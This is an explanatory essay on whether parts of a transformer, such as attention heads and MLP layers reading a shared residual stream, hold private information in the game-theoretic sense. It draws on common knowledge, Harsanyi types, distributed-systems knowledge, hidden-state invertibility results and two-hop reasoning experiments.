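# Whether components inside a neural network have private information in the game-theoretic sense

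## What would it mean for a part of a neural network to have private information?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. In game theory, private information is something relevant to the players' choices that one player knows and another does not. A car seller who knows that the gearbox is failing has private information, and so does a bidder who knows what a painting is worth to her. A neural network is a mathematical function with many small parts that pass numbers to one another between input and output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what these parts compute, often describe this exchange as communication. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, asks whether the parts of a language model share channels in a "broadcast" style or favour more "private" ones. This raises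 the question of whether one part of a network can hold information that another lacks, and whether that would be private information in the game theorist's sense or only something that resembles it.

Attention heads are components of a language model that carry information from one word of a text to another. Suppose an early head, C, adds its result, a list of numbers, to a running total that the model keeps for the current word. Many other components add their results to the same total. Later, heads A and B both take this total as input. Their inputs are identical, and each contains C's result only as part of the sum. Do A and B have the same information about what C did?

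### How the parts of a transformer share one vector

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, at each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, the numbers that stand for the token and its place in the text, and each layer then adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and every layer communicates through it. Wang writes out the sum for a given position i, where the vector has 768 entries in the model GPT-2 small:

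x(i) = embedding of the token + embedding of the position + the sum of the outputs of all earlier components

Writing to the residual stream means adding a vector to it, and reading from it means multiplying it by a matrix of weights, so neither word implies a mind.

An attention head computes a "query" from the stream at the current position and a "key" from the stream at every position up to and including that one. It compares the query with each key and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It also computes a "value" at each position and averages the values using those weights. It then multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel, so none of them receives what the others in that layer compute.

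A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer follows the heads and works on one position at a time. Each neuron multiplies the stream by a single direction to get one number, passes that number through a nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of another direction to the stream. So heads move information between positions, and MLP layers transform what is already at a position. A component's output stays in the stream unless a later component writes its negative. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the same text produces the same numbers in every component.

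A simplified version of the opening case shows what follows for A and B. Suppose the stream has two entries and only two things vary. The embedding contributes (1, 0) if the current word has a capital letter and nothing otherwise. Head C contributes (0, 1) if the word has occurred earlier in the text and nothing otherwise. Head A reads the first entry, head B reads the second, and another head, D, reads their sum.

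| Capital letter? | Earlier occurrence? | Stream | A receives | B receives | D receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| yes | yes | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Heads A, B and D all read from the same vector, but the numbers they get differ in what they reveal about C's result. A's number never changes with C's result, while B's number is C's result. D's number determines C's result when it is 0 or 2 but not when it is 1, because a capital letter alone and an earlier occurrence alone both give a total of 1. In this sense, a component receives only its read-out from the stream.

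Real heads are messier. Each operates on comparatively small subspaces, often of 64 or 128 dimensions according to Elhage and colleagues, and draws on many positions at once. The pattern still occurs in trained models. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers, traces how two language models write features into small subspaces of the stream that later layers read. Burial also makes information measurably harder for an outside observer to recover. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic groups, the best read-out from the stream correlated with survey data on religion and party at 0.26, against 0.60 for the best single head. Picking the best head biases the comparison in favor of heads, but their advantage held for five of six pairs of attributes after a correction for the selection.

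### States, partitions and common knowledge

Game theorists represent a player's information by which states the player can tell apart. A state is a description of everything that matters to the problem. Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a coin and look only at their own. There are four states: HH, HT, TH and TT, with Ann's coin first. Ann cannot tell HH from HT, or TH from TT, so her information sorts the states into the groups {HH, HT} and {TH, TT}. This grouping is her information partition. Ben's partition is {HH, TH} and {HT, TT}. In a given state, a player knows a fact if it holds in every state in the same group. In HH, Ann knows that her coin shows heads but not whether the coins match.

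A public signal is one that all players receive and see the others receive. Suppose a referee who has looked at both coins truthfully announces, "At least one coin shows heads." In HH, this changes what Ann knows about Ben's knowledge, even though each of them can already see a head. Before the announcement, Ann had to allow for HT, in which Ben would see tails and could not rule out TT. So she did not know that Ben knew there was a head until the referee announced it.

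Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) defines an event as common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. It proves that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their revised probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those revised probabilities must be equal. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first explicit analysis of common knowledge in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* entry.

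When the set of states is finite, a simple test can check the endless chain. Two states are linked if some player cannot tell them apart. A fact is common knowledge in a state if it holds in every state reachable along these links. Before the announcement, Ann cannot tell HH from HT and Ben cannot tell HT from TT, so the links lead from HH to TT, which has no heads. The announcement cuts the link to TT, so from HH one can now reach only HT and TH, both of which contain a head.

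Joint access matters here as much as content. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) tell the same story with a father who addresses a group of muddy children. They add that telling each child the same thing in private would have helped nobody.

### Types and private monitoring

Partitions describe only information, while games also include payoffs. The standard way to model private information in games comes from Harsanyi (1967), *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. If two firms do not know each other's costs, firm 1 must guess firm 2's costs, firm 2's guess about firm 1's costs, firm 2's guess about firm 1's guess, and so on. Harsanyi avoided this regress by assuming that, before play begins, chance draws a type for each player from a joint probability distribution that every player knows, and each player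 learns only their own type. Course notes from MIT use "type" and "private information" as synonyms.

With two firms and two cost levels, there are again four states. Suppose both firms have low costs with probability 0.4, both have high costs with probability 0.4, and each mixed case has probability 0.1. A firm that learns its own costs are low can then calculate that its rival's are low with probability 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%, and set its price accordingly. The model needs only one number per firm and one shared distribution, instead of an infinite tower of beliefs about beliefs.

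In Harsanyi's model, each player has a set of available strategies and a payoff function that depends on the players' types, so a type is more than a fact that someone happens to know. For example, a firm's low costs change its payoff from a price war. Harsanyi also called a type an "attribute vector" because it sums up the player's resources, tastes and beliefs.

Types describe what players know before they act, while private monitoring concerns what they learn about each other's actions in a repeated game. Under private monitoring, each player gets a separate signal of what happened that the others cannot see, whereas under public monitoring everyone gets the same signal. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, cites George Stigler's example of firms that set prices and observe only their own sales, which depend on everyone's prices and on random swings in demand. Kandori (2001),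 in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the mathematical difficulty of such games to the lack of any information shared by the players.

Wolitzky illustrates the difficulty with a two-round example. In the first round, each of two players cooperates or defects. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other loses 1. In the second round, each picks a good or a bad option, which pays 3 each if both pick good, 1 each if both pick bad, and nothing if they differ. The natural plan is to cooperate, then pick good after a good signal about the first round and bad after a bad one, so that the second round rewards or punishes play in the first. The four states are the four combinations of the players' signals.

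Suppose that both players have cooperated and that each signal still goes wrong one time in ten. (These probabilities are illustrative; the payoffs are Wolitzky's.) If the signals nearly always agree, with both good 89% of the time, both bad 9% and each of the two mismatches 1%, a player who gets a bad signal thinks there is a 90% chance that the other got one too. Picking bad is then worth 0.9 and picking good 0.3, so the player carries out the punishment. If the signals are independent, there is still a 90% chance that the other player's signal is good. Picking good is then worth 2.7 and picking bad 0.1, so the player ignores the bad signal, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter defection. Wolitzky proves that with independent signals, however small the noise, both players defect in the first round of every strict equilibrium (one in which each player has a single best reply). Equilibria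 in which players randomise can restore cooperation, but they are delicate to construct. Each player's information about the other's conduct is equally accurate in both versions of the example. The versions differ only in what each player can infer about the other's information, and that is enough to determine whether the two can cooperate.

### Knowledge without a knower

Halpern and Moses extended these concepts from people and firms to computers that exchange messages. Designers of such systems already spoke informally of knowledge, for example by arguing that a sender "knows" a packet has arrived once it receives an acknowledgement. Halpern and Moses made this usage exact. At each moment of each possible run of the system, each processor has a view, which is some function of what has happened to it so far. A processor knows a fact if the fact holds at every moment of every possible run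 in which it has the same view. This is the rule for Ann's coins with "view" in place of "what she can see". A processor can know a fact in this sense without being aware of it or computing anything.

Others have since applied the rule to machine learning. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) uses it for a classifier that receives only some of the features of the case it must decide. *Logical Information Cells I* (2021), which studies what the layers of small trained networks hold, mentions in passing that one could compare layers and ask what one knows about another.

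Because the network's weights are fixed, the input text determines every number in it, so a state is a text, and the set of states is the set of texts that one counts as possible. An attention head's view is its read-out, which consists of the query at the current position and the keys and values at every position it can draw on. The head knows a fact about another component if the fact is true for every text that would give the head the same read-out. In the table above, A never knows whether C found an earlier occurrence, B always does, and D does in two states out of four. Halpern and Moses also define distributed knowledge, which a group has of a fact if someone who combined its members' views would know it. Neither A nor B alone knows whether exactly one of the two conditions holds, but together they have distributed knowledge of it.

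Three choices go into this translation, and each can change the answer. The first is what to count as a component's view. Halpern and Moses hold that the right meaning of "knows" for a processor depends on the application. They point out that if processors share a memory and their knowledge is based on its contents, all levels of group knowledge are the same, so whatever any processor knows is common knowledge. With separate memories, the levels can differ. A residual stream looks like a shared memory, and if each head's view is the whole stream, then A, B and D have identical knowledge and no asymmetry between them is possible. The reason to use the read-out as the view instead is that nothing else about the stream affects what a head does, so a head gives exactly the same output for two streams that differ only in directions it ignores.

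We must also choose the set of possible texts. If capital letters occurred on every repeated word and nowhere else, the two middle rows of the table would disappear, and A would know C's result perfectly without reading anything C wrote. So what a component knows depends on regularities in the data as well as on the weights.

The last choice concerns computation. A real read-out is a list of decimal numbers, and two different texts will seldom give exactly the same list. Under a literal reading of the definition, a head may therefore count as knowing almost everything about its text, including much that its own arithmetic could never extract. Halpern and Moses concede that their definition ignores computing power, and that a different one is needed where knowledge has to reflect what a processor can actually do.

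### A thin question and a thick one

The problem contains two questions. The thin question is whether a network's components have different partitions, meaning that they differ in what they can tell apart. Such a difference is an informational asymmetry. The thick question is whether the components also have choices and interests that make the difference matter strategically, as it does for the firm with low costs.

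Harsanyi's game consists of the players' strategy sets, the ranges of their types, their payoff functions and the joint distribution of the types. Without the strategies and payoffs, it is a set of variables, each observed by one party, with a probability distribution over them. The thin sense of private information requires only this. Two thermostats in different rooms have private information in the thin sense, since one responds to the kitchen's temperature and the other to the bedroom's. But the kitchen thermostat doesn't have private information in the sense that a car seller does, because it gains nothing when the bedroom thermostat lacks that information.

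Answering yes to the thin question can have large consequences even where no interests conflict. Halpern and Moses give the example of two generals who win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger who may get lost. General A proposes attacking at dawn but will not march without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. B then will not march without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived. Each delivery adds one level of "knows that the other knows", and no finite number of levels is enough. Halpern and Moses prove that an attack requires common knowledge of the attack, so any protocol that rules out a lone attack will never produce an attack. The generals fail because of the structure of their information, even though they want the same thing.

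A trained head has no choice about its output, which is fixed by its read-out, but this doesn't settle the thick question. A strategy in Harsanyi's theory is also a function, from a player's type to an action, and the generals in the formal proof follow protocols that fix in advance what each will do in every situation. From outside, a strategy looks like a fixed rule from information to output. It is harder to say whose payoff the rule serves. Training ordinarily adjusts all the weights to reduce a single measure of error for the whole network, and economists call a problem in which members hold different information but share one payoff a team problem. Whether a network's components form a team, a set of rivals, or neither depends on facts about training that partitions don't capture.

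### Why the choice of unit matters

So far the unit has been the attention head, and other choices of unit give other answers. If A and B are treated as one component, its partition separates all four states in the table, so it may have information that another reader of the same stream lacks, but not the reverse. In general, a group can distinguish any states that one of its members can. An MLP neuron receives one number from the stream, but its layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, as Elhage and colleagues note, so the layer as a whole can take in far more of the vector than any one neuron.

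Choosing larger units also makes some communication internal to a unit. Wang scored every pair of components in several models, about 630 million pairs in GPT-2 small, by how well the directions one writes line up with those the other reads, and found that the heads fall into communities. One of these contains all five of the model's induction heads, which let it copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Disabling that community reduced the model's copying from context by 94.7%. The heads in this community pass a good deal of information to one another, but none of it counts as communication between parties if the whole community is treated as one party.

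Interpretability researchers also disagree about the right unit. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers, because single heads and single neurons respond to several unrelated things and some representations may stretch over several layers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that "feature" can refer to an individual neuron, a direction in the stream, an entry in a learned dictionary, or a node in a circuit (a set of components that together carry out some task). Learned dictionaries do not resolve the disagreement, since they do not give a unique decomposition of a model's activity (*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, 2026). According to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), any analysis based on a wrong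 assumption about the basic units will fail.

For the thin question, this is a minor problem that can be handled by naming the unit each time, since every choice of unit has a definite partition. It is a more serious problem for the thick question. Harsanyi's games begin with a list of players, each with their own strategies and payoffs, and the theory doesn't explain how to identify the players. Firms and generals are already separate, but one head in a network may serve in several circuits. If circuits were the players, the same head would be acting for more than one of them at once.

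## Does the shared residual stream make every component's output public?

In the toy table above, heads A, B and D have different information about C's result because each reads out only its own narrow part of the stream. This doesn't settle how much the stream itself holds. No head could recover C's result if the stream lost it, but if the stream keeps a complete record, any privacy must come from how and when components read. The evidence favours a complete record, at least in theory.

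### Why the stream looks like a public record

Elhage and colleagues described the residual stream as a communication channel. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), a study of alternatives to the standard way of summing layer outputs, points out that in a standard transformer each output enters the sum with the same fixed weight of one. So a layer cannot send its output to one later layer but not another. Whatever it adds is part of the vector from which every later layer at that position starts, unless something cancels it on the way.

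Disturbances spread in the same way. If an experimenter slightly alters one head's output in a freshly initialised transformer, the change stays in the stream and affects the input of every later layer at that position. Attention weights in an untrained model are close to uniform, so each later head roughly averages over all the positions it can attend to, and the change reaches every later position too.

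In the LessWrong post *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling*, johnswentworth (2023) proposes that a randomly initialised network throws away nearly all information by default, so channels between its parts are scarce. The post contrasts this with systems where channels are everywhere and it is hard to wall off any part, such as a nineteenth-century family of twelve in a 500-square-foot home, where everyone knows what everyone else is doing all the time. A transformer looks more like the crowded home, because its residual stream carries each output forward by default and removing one takes extra work.

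Still, a disturbance can reach every position and be very faint there. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) observes that in a fixed transformer, the weight a head gives to any single position is at most a constant divided by the number of positions. The constant can be large, since a trained head may put most of its weight on one word, but it does not grow with the text. So as the text gets longer, the effect one word can have through any head shrinks towards zero.

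Outputs also aren't easy to separate once they have been added together. Later layers apply nonlinear functions to the whole sum, so the effect of one output depends on what else is in the vector. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* warns interpretability researchers not to mistake additive updates for linearity, a much stronger property.

### Different texts leave different vectors

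Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer's residual stream almost always preserves which text went in. This is surprising because a transformer rescales its vectors, averages them and passes them through nonlinear functions, and each of these operations can send different inputs to the same output. A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. The theorem covers transformers with a finite vocabulary, a limit on the length of the text, and smooth components. If the weights are drawn at random from any distribution with a density, such as a bell curve, and trained by gradient descent for any finite number of steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, then with probability one any two different texts give different vectors at their last token.

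The proof fixes two texts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the weights. Because the components are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this function is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the texts different final vectors. For example, if the texts differ at an early word, a head that attends almost entirely to that word passes the difference on to the last position. Randomly drawn weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the zero-volume set. Gradient training preserves this result because each step is also a smooth map and, outside another negligible set, cannot flatten a region of weights to zero volume.

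The theorem has exceptions. If two tokens have identical embeddings, texts that differ only by swapping them are indistinguishable. The proof also doesn't cover non-smooth activation functions or quantisation (storing weights as coarsely rounded numbers).

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from four datasets and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted two vectors as a collision if they were within 0.000001 of each other, and found none at any layer in any model. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten closest prompts and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. They also found none in models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits. These tests cover a tiny share of all possible texts, but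 the second one focused on prompts where a collision seemed most likely.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text from the stream. It works because the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. SIPIT runs candidates for the first token through the model until it finds the one whose vector matches, then does the same for each later token in turn. It exactly recovered all 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2 small, in 28 seconds on average, while trying candidates in random order took over an hour. On rounded versions of two larger models, it was equally accurate and tried under 0.22% of the vocabulary per token on average. SIPIT needs the vectors at all positions. The theorem implies that the last vector alone would be enough, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

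*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) shows that the difficulty of recovering a prompt depends heavily on the search method. Its method adjusts a continuous vector until the model's output matches the target, then looks for the nearest real token. On ten-token prompts in GPT-2 small, this recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly and took about 15 seconds per token. With more steps and 10,000 candidates per token instead of 2,000, it recovered 97.5% at about 28 seconds per token. SIPIT recovered every prompt in a sample of 100 at 0.65 seconds per token. The failures were mostly on common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close together, while names and technical terms were recovered almost perfectly. The stream held enough information to identify all of these tokens, so the errors came from the search.

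The vector at the last position determines the text so far, and therefore the output of every component, including layers that have yet to run. An observer with the whole vector, the weights and unlimited time could work out what every head has written and what later layers will write. If each component's view is the whole stream, its partition puts every text in a group of its own, and everything it knows is common knowledge, as in Halpern and Moses's case of a shared memory.

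The strict sense assumes exact arithmetic, which computers don't have. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that certain different texts give last-token vectors that are arbitrarily close together, and that the low-precision number formats in common use worsen the problem. The model then cannot respond differently to the two texts, which causes errors in tasks such as counting and copying. Both theorems can be true, since two vectors may differ by less than the number format can represent. For example, suppose a head averages a value of 1 over 10,000 positions, but one position holds 0 instead. The average falls from 1 to 0.9999. Half precision, a common 16-bit format, has no number between about 0.9995 and 1, so the computer stores 1 in both cases.

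Deliberately adding noise to the vectors can hide the text too, but it damages the model's predictions. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, trained a program that recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts exactly from clean vectors and none after he added a particular kind of random noise. He then tested 1,536 ways of adding noise to the vectors at a single layer. None left both the text moderately well hidden and the model's predictions moderately intact. In these tests, noise that hid the text also removed information the model was using.

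### What the stream leaves out

An attention head has less information than an observer with the weights and unlimited time. It receives other components' outputs only as a sum, has only its own weights, and runs at one position and one depth. Each of these limits the information available to it.

Since the stream is a total, it does not come with a list of who wrote what. Suppose the embedding is (0, 0) and only layers 3 and 4 have written anything:

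| | Layer 3 writes | Layer 4 writes | Layer 5 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 4) |
| Text 2 | (0, 2) | (3, 2) | (3, 4) |

Layer 5 receives the same vector in both cases, so nothing it computes can depend on which pair of writes produced it. According to the injectivity theorem, an exact tie almost never happens in a real model. If layer 4 had written (3, 2.01) for the second text, the totals would differ, and in principle the vector would be enough to determine which layer wrote what. But to use that information, layer 5 would have to respond to a difference of 0.01 in one entry, and its output may be nearly the same for 4 and 4.01.

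*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the problem as one of addressing. A feature from layer 3 is still present in the sum at layer 30, but layer 30 cannot go back and read layer 3's output separately. Some recent designs change this. In Attention Residuals, a method from the Kimi team, each layer has a learned query that scores the outputs of all earlier layers, and the layer receives an average weighted by those scores. *Depth Memory* (2026) writes the input to layer l as

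input(l) = the sum over all earlier outputs i of α(l, i) × output(i)

where the weights α(l, i) are positive and add up to one. If layer 5 in the example gave 0.9 of its weight to layer 3 and 0.1 to layer 4, it would receive (1.9, 1.2) for the first text and (0.3, 2.0) for the second, and could easily tell them apart. It would still receive a mixture, although one in which it can favour particular writers. Storing every earlier output takes memory, so some models use a coarser version. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) groups its layers into blocks of eight and adds up the outputs within each block, which brings back the plain sum on a smaller scale. How far a component's output remains separately readable is therefore a design choice.

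The stream also carries outputs without the weights that produced them. Suppose head C adds (0, 1) whenever the current word has occurred earlier in the text, and another version of C does so only if the word occurred within the last hundred words. On a short text, the two versions write the same thing. The stream reveals C's action on this text but not its strategy, meaning what it would have done on other texts. The analysis by partitions avoids this gap by taking the weights as given, much as Harsanyi assumed that every player knows the distribution from which chance draws the types. Both recovery methods also need the weights, because they work by running the model on candidate tokens. A head can't do this, because it can apply only its own weights to the stream.

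The last two limits come from the order of computation. Causal masking restricts a head to its own position and earlier ones, so it has no access to later words. In the phrase "the performer of Imagine is", the stream at "Imagine" is the same whatever follows. This asymmetry would remain even with unlimited computing power, because the beginning of a text written by someone else does not determine how it continues. The other limit is depth. A head in layer 10 reads the stream at earlier positions as it enters layer 10, so it never receives what layers 10 and above write there.

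Finally, early layers receive nothing from later ones during a single pass. In the strict sense this hides little, because the early vectors already determine the text and therefore everything the later layers will compute. Researchers can test whether this matters in practice by passing a later layer's result back to an early layer and checking whether the model does better.

### Two-hop questions and results that arrive too late

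A two-hop question chains two facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, called the bridge entity, and from him to Yoko Ono. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (*Hopping Too Late*, 2024) built 82,020 such questions from the database Wikidata. For each of six models, they discarded questions that the model could answer without the song or without the word "performer", because the model might have been guessing from a loose association. They then gathered cases in which the model knew both facts separately but got the combined question wrong.

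To find out where the bridge entity appears, Biran and colleagues copied a vector from one layer into a different prompt, one that leads the model to describe whatever is in a placeholder, and checked whether the model named John Lennon. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at the word "Imagine" around layer 8, on average, when the model answered correctly. The final answer first appeared at the last word around layer 17. They concluded that the early layers resolve the first fact, the middle layers move the result to the last word, and the later layers look up the second fact. This suggests that a model might fail when the bridge entity arrives late, because the layers that could have looked up the spouse may already have run.

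They tested this with a technique they call back-patching. They ran the question once and recorded the vector at some layer, then ran it again with that vector inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. The early layers thus received a result they never get in a normal pass. The table gives the share of failed questions that the model then answered correctly, depending on where they inserted the vector.

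| Model | Failed questions | Success at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") | Success at the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% |

These figures are best read as upper limits, because a question counts as a success if any combination of a later and an earlier layer produces the right answer. A model with 32 layers offers up to 496 such combinations, and one with 80 layers up to 3,160, so some successes may reflect the number of attempts. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, since only some combinations work and nobody knows how to choose them in advance. But the results show that, for a good share of the failures, the model already had what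 it needed to answer and its layers had used it in the wrong order.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on this sequence. It applied the same decoding method to questions with up to four hops, in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. For two-hop questions, it found the same order as Biran and colleagues. In Llama 3, the bridge entity first appeared at the subject of the question around layer 5, and the answer first appeared at the last word around layer 10. For four-hop questions the order reversed, with the first bridge entity appearing around layer 6 and the final answer around layer 4. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many loosely associated facts at once and that later attention layers pick out the relevant ones. On this view, back-patching works by restoring recall that was too weak the first time.

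Decoding from early layers is noisy, and the model doesn't necessarily use an answer that a researcher can decode, so Liu and colleagues also disturbed the early vectors at the last few words. This hurt GPT-J more than disturbing the subject did, and hurt the stronger Llama 3 much less. They point out that causal masking prevents an early guess at the last word from influencing the words before it. The two accounts differ on what models usually do, but share the constraint that within a single pass no layer receives what a later one has computed.

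### Determined by the stream, or available from it

Back-patching can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The vector that the experimenter inserts is computed from the same question by the same weights, so it contains nothing that the question did not already determine. This is puzzling if information is only a matter of what determines what, but the concept of usable information accounts for it.

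Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an observer who can use only a limited set of prediction rules, which they call V. Each rule takes a signal X and assigns probabilities to the possible values of some unknown Y. The uncertainty that remains after receiving X is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V can achieve, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule gave to the true value:

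H_V(Y | X) = the minimum over rules f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

(Strictly, it is an infimum, a limit that the rules may approach without reaching.) The usable information that X provides about Y is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with having no signal, written ∅:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The observer must always be allowed to ignore X, which guarantees that the result is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Xu and colleagues use the example of an intercepted encrypted message. In Shannon's sense, it contains everything about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt it, but it contains almost nothing for an observer who cannot break the cipher. Decrypting the message can therefore add information under this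 measure, whereas processing a signal never adds information under Shannon's.

The toy table of capital letters and repeated words gives a concrete example. Suppose its four cases are equally likely, and let Y be whether exactly one of the two conditions holds. Y is true in two of the four cases, so without a signal the uncertainty is 1 bit. The stream determines Y completely, so the Shannon information is also 1 bit. Now suppose V contains only rules that take a weighted sum of the stream's entries and turn it into a probability that rises or falls steadily with the sum. The best such rule assigns a probability of one half in every case, because any weights that improve the prediction in one case worsen it at least as much in others. The usable information is therefore 0. If an MLP layer writes a 1 to a third entry of the stream whenever exactly one condition holds, the same rules can predict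 Y from that entry, and the usable information rises to 1 bit, although the stream contains no more information about the text than before.

In a network, let X be the stream, Y another component's result, and V the read-outs open to the component in question. Two components then have asymmetric information if they can extract different amounts of information about the same Y. Unlike the strict definition, this one accounts for sums that are hard to separate and answers that are implicit in the text until some layer works them out. It also requires a judgement about what to include in V, because a very rich family of read-outs makes everything public again and a very poor one makes everything look hidden. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the related point that what is usable depends on the model that receives a representation as well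 as on the representation.

Bell's measurements suggest that much of what makes a text recoverable may lie in directions of the residual stream to which the model's prediction is fairly insensitive. He located the 128 directions in which small changes to the vector affect the prediction most, and measured how much of the distance between neighbouring prompts lies along them. Across ten models, the share was close to what 128 random directions would capture, which is roughly √(128/d) for a stream with d dimensions. For GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, that is about 41%.

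### Passes, tokens and training steps

The limit on early layers applies only within a single forward pass. When a model emits a token, that token becomes part of the input at the next position, where every layer can use it. If the model writes "John Lennon" before it tries to name his spouse, a result from its late layers becomes available to its early ones without an experimenter having to move it there. Biran and colleagues expect that prompting a model to write out its reasoning would work far better on multi-hop questions than back-patching does. But each token carries little information. A single choice from Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens conveys at most 17 bits, while the residual stream holds thousands of numbers at each position. A late result that doesn't influence the emitted text reaches later positions only through attention in the layers above it.

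Training also carries information backwards through the network, on a slower timescale. A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, the measure of error. An early layer's weights affect the loss through the later layers, so their update depends on the later layers' weights and outputs. The early layer receives only one number per weight, not the later weights themselves.

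| Time scale | What a component can draw on | What stays out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Layers within one pass | The sum of earlier layers' outputs, at its own position and at earlier ones | Later layers, other heads in the same layer, later positions, other components' weights |
| Successive tokens | All the text so far, including what the model has emitted, from the first layer up | Late results at earlier positions that did not shape the emitted text, unless the component sits in a still later layer |
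| Training steps | A gradient for each of its own weights, which depends on the rest of the network | Other components' weights and updates, except through their effect on its inputs and gradients |

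## How much of the stream can one component read, and what do two readers know in common?

A component's weights determine how much of the stream it can read. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 entries at each token position. A neuron takes one weighted sum of these entries, so it reads a single direction of the stream. An attention head has separate query, key and value matrices. Each matrix turns the 768 entries into 64 numbers, so it reads up to 64 dimensions.

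| Unit in GPT-2 small | Numbers it computes from the stream at one position | Dimensions of the stream it can read there |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 1 | 1 |
| One head's query, key or value | 64 | up to 64 |
| One head, all three together | 192 | up to 192 |
| The 12 heads of one layer, queries only | 768 | up to 768 |
| The 3,072 neurons of one MLP layer | 3,072 | up to 768 |

How much of the stream a component can read depends on where one draws the component's boundary. A neuron ignores 767 of the 768 dimensions, while the MLP layer that contains it may ignore none. The number of dimensions a component can read is also only an upper limit on how many it uses. Wang notes that trained heads often effectively use far fewer than 64 dimensions. A head also compares keys with queries, so a key direction that no query matches has no influence on where the head attends.

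Before each read, GPT-2's layer normalisation subtracts the average of the 768 entries from every entry and divides the results by their standard deviation. The subtraction removes the same dimension for every reader, so strictly no unit can read more than 767. The division scales each read-out by a number that depends on the whole vector, so even a neuron's input varies slightly with directions it does not read.

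### The overlap between two readers

Two heads in the same layer receive the same vector at each position. Let U be the subspace that head 1 reads and V the subspace that head 2 reads, and suppose for now that the stream can hold any 768 real numbers. The test for common knowledge used for Ann's and Ben's coins, which follows links between states that someone cannot tell apart, works here too. Head 1 cannot tell the stream x from x + n if n is at right angles to U, and head 2 cannot if n is at right angles to V. Following the links therefore means adding vectors of both kinds, as many as one likes. If ⊥ marks all the vectors at right angles to a subspace, and U ∩ V is the set of directions that both heads read, then

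U⊥ + V⊥ = (U ∩ V)⊥

The links can change every part of the stream except its component in the overlap, so the two heads have common knowledge of exactly that component.

Two generic heads, meaning heads whose subspaces have no special relation to each other, read no direction in common. Random subspaces of a 768-dimensional space share a direction only if their dimensions add up to more than 768, and two heads together read at most 384, even counting query, key and value. Head 1's read-out is therefore compatible with every possible read-out of head 2, so in the strict sense head 1 knows nothing about what head 2 receives. Layer normalisation doesn't change this, because the hundreds of dimensions that neither head reads can be adjusted to give the vector its required size.

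An MLP layer that reads the whole stream at the current position reads everything a head reads there. The head's information about that position is therefore common knowledge between them, and only the MLP layer has any additional information about it.

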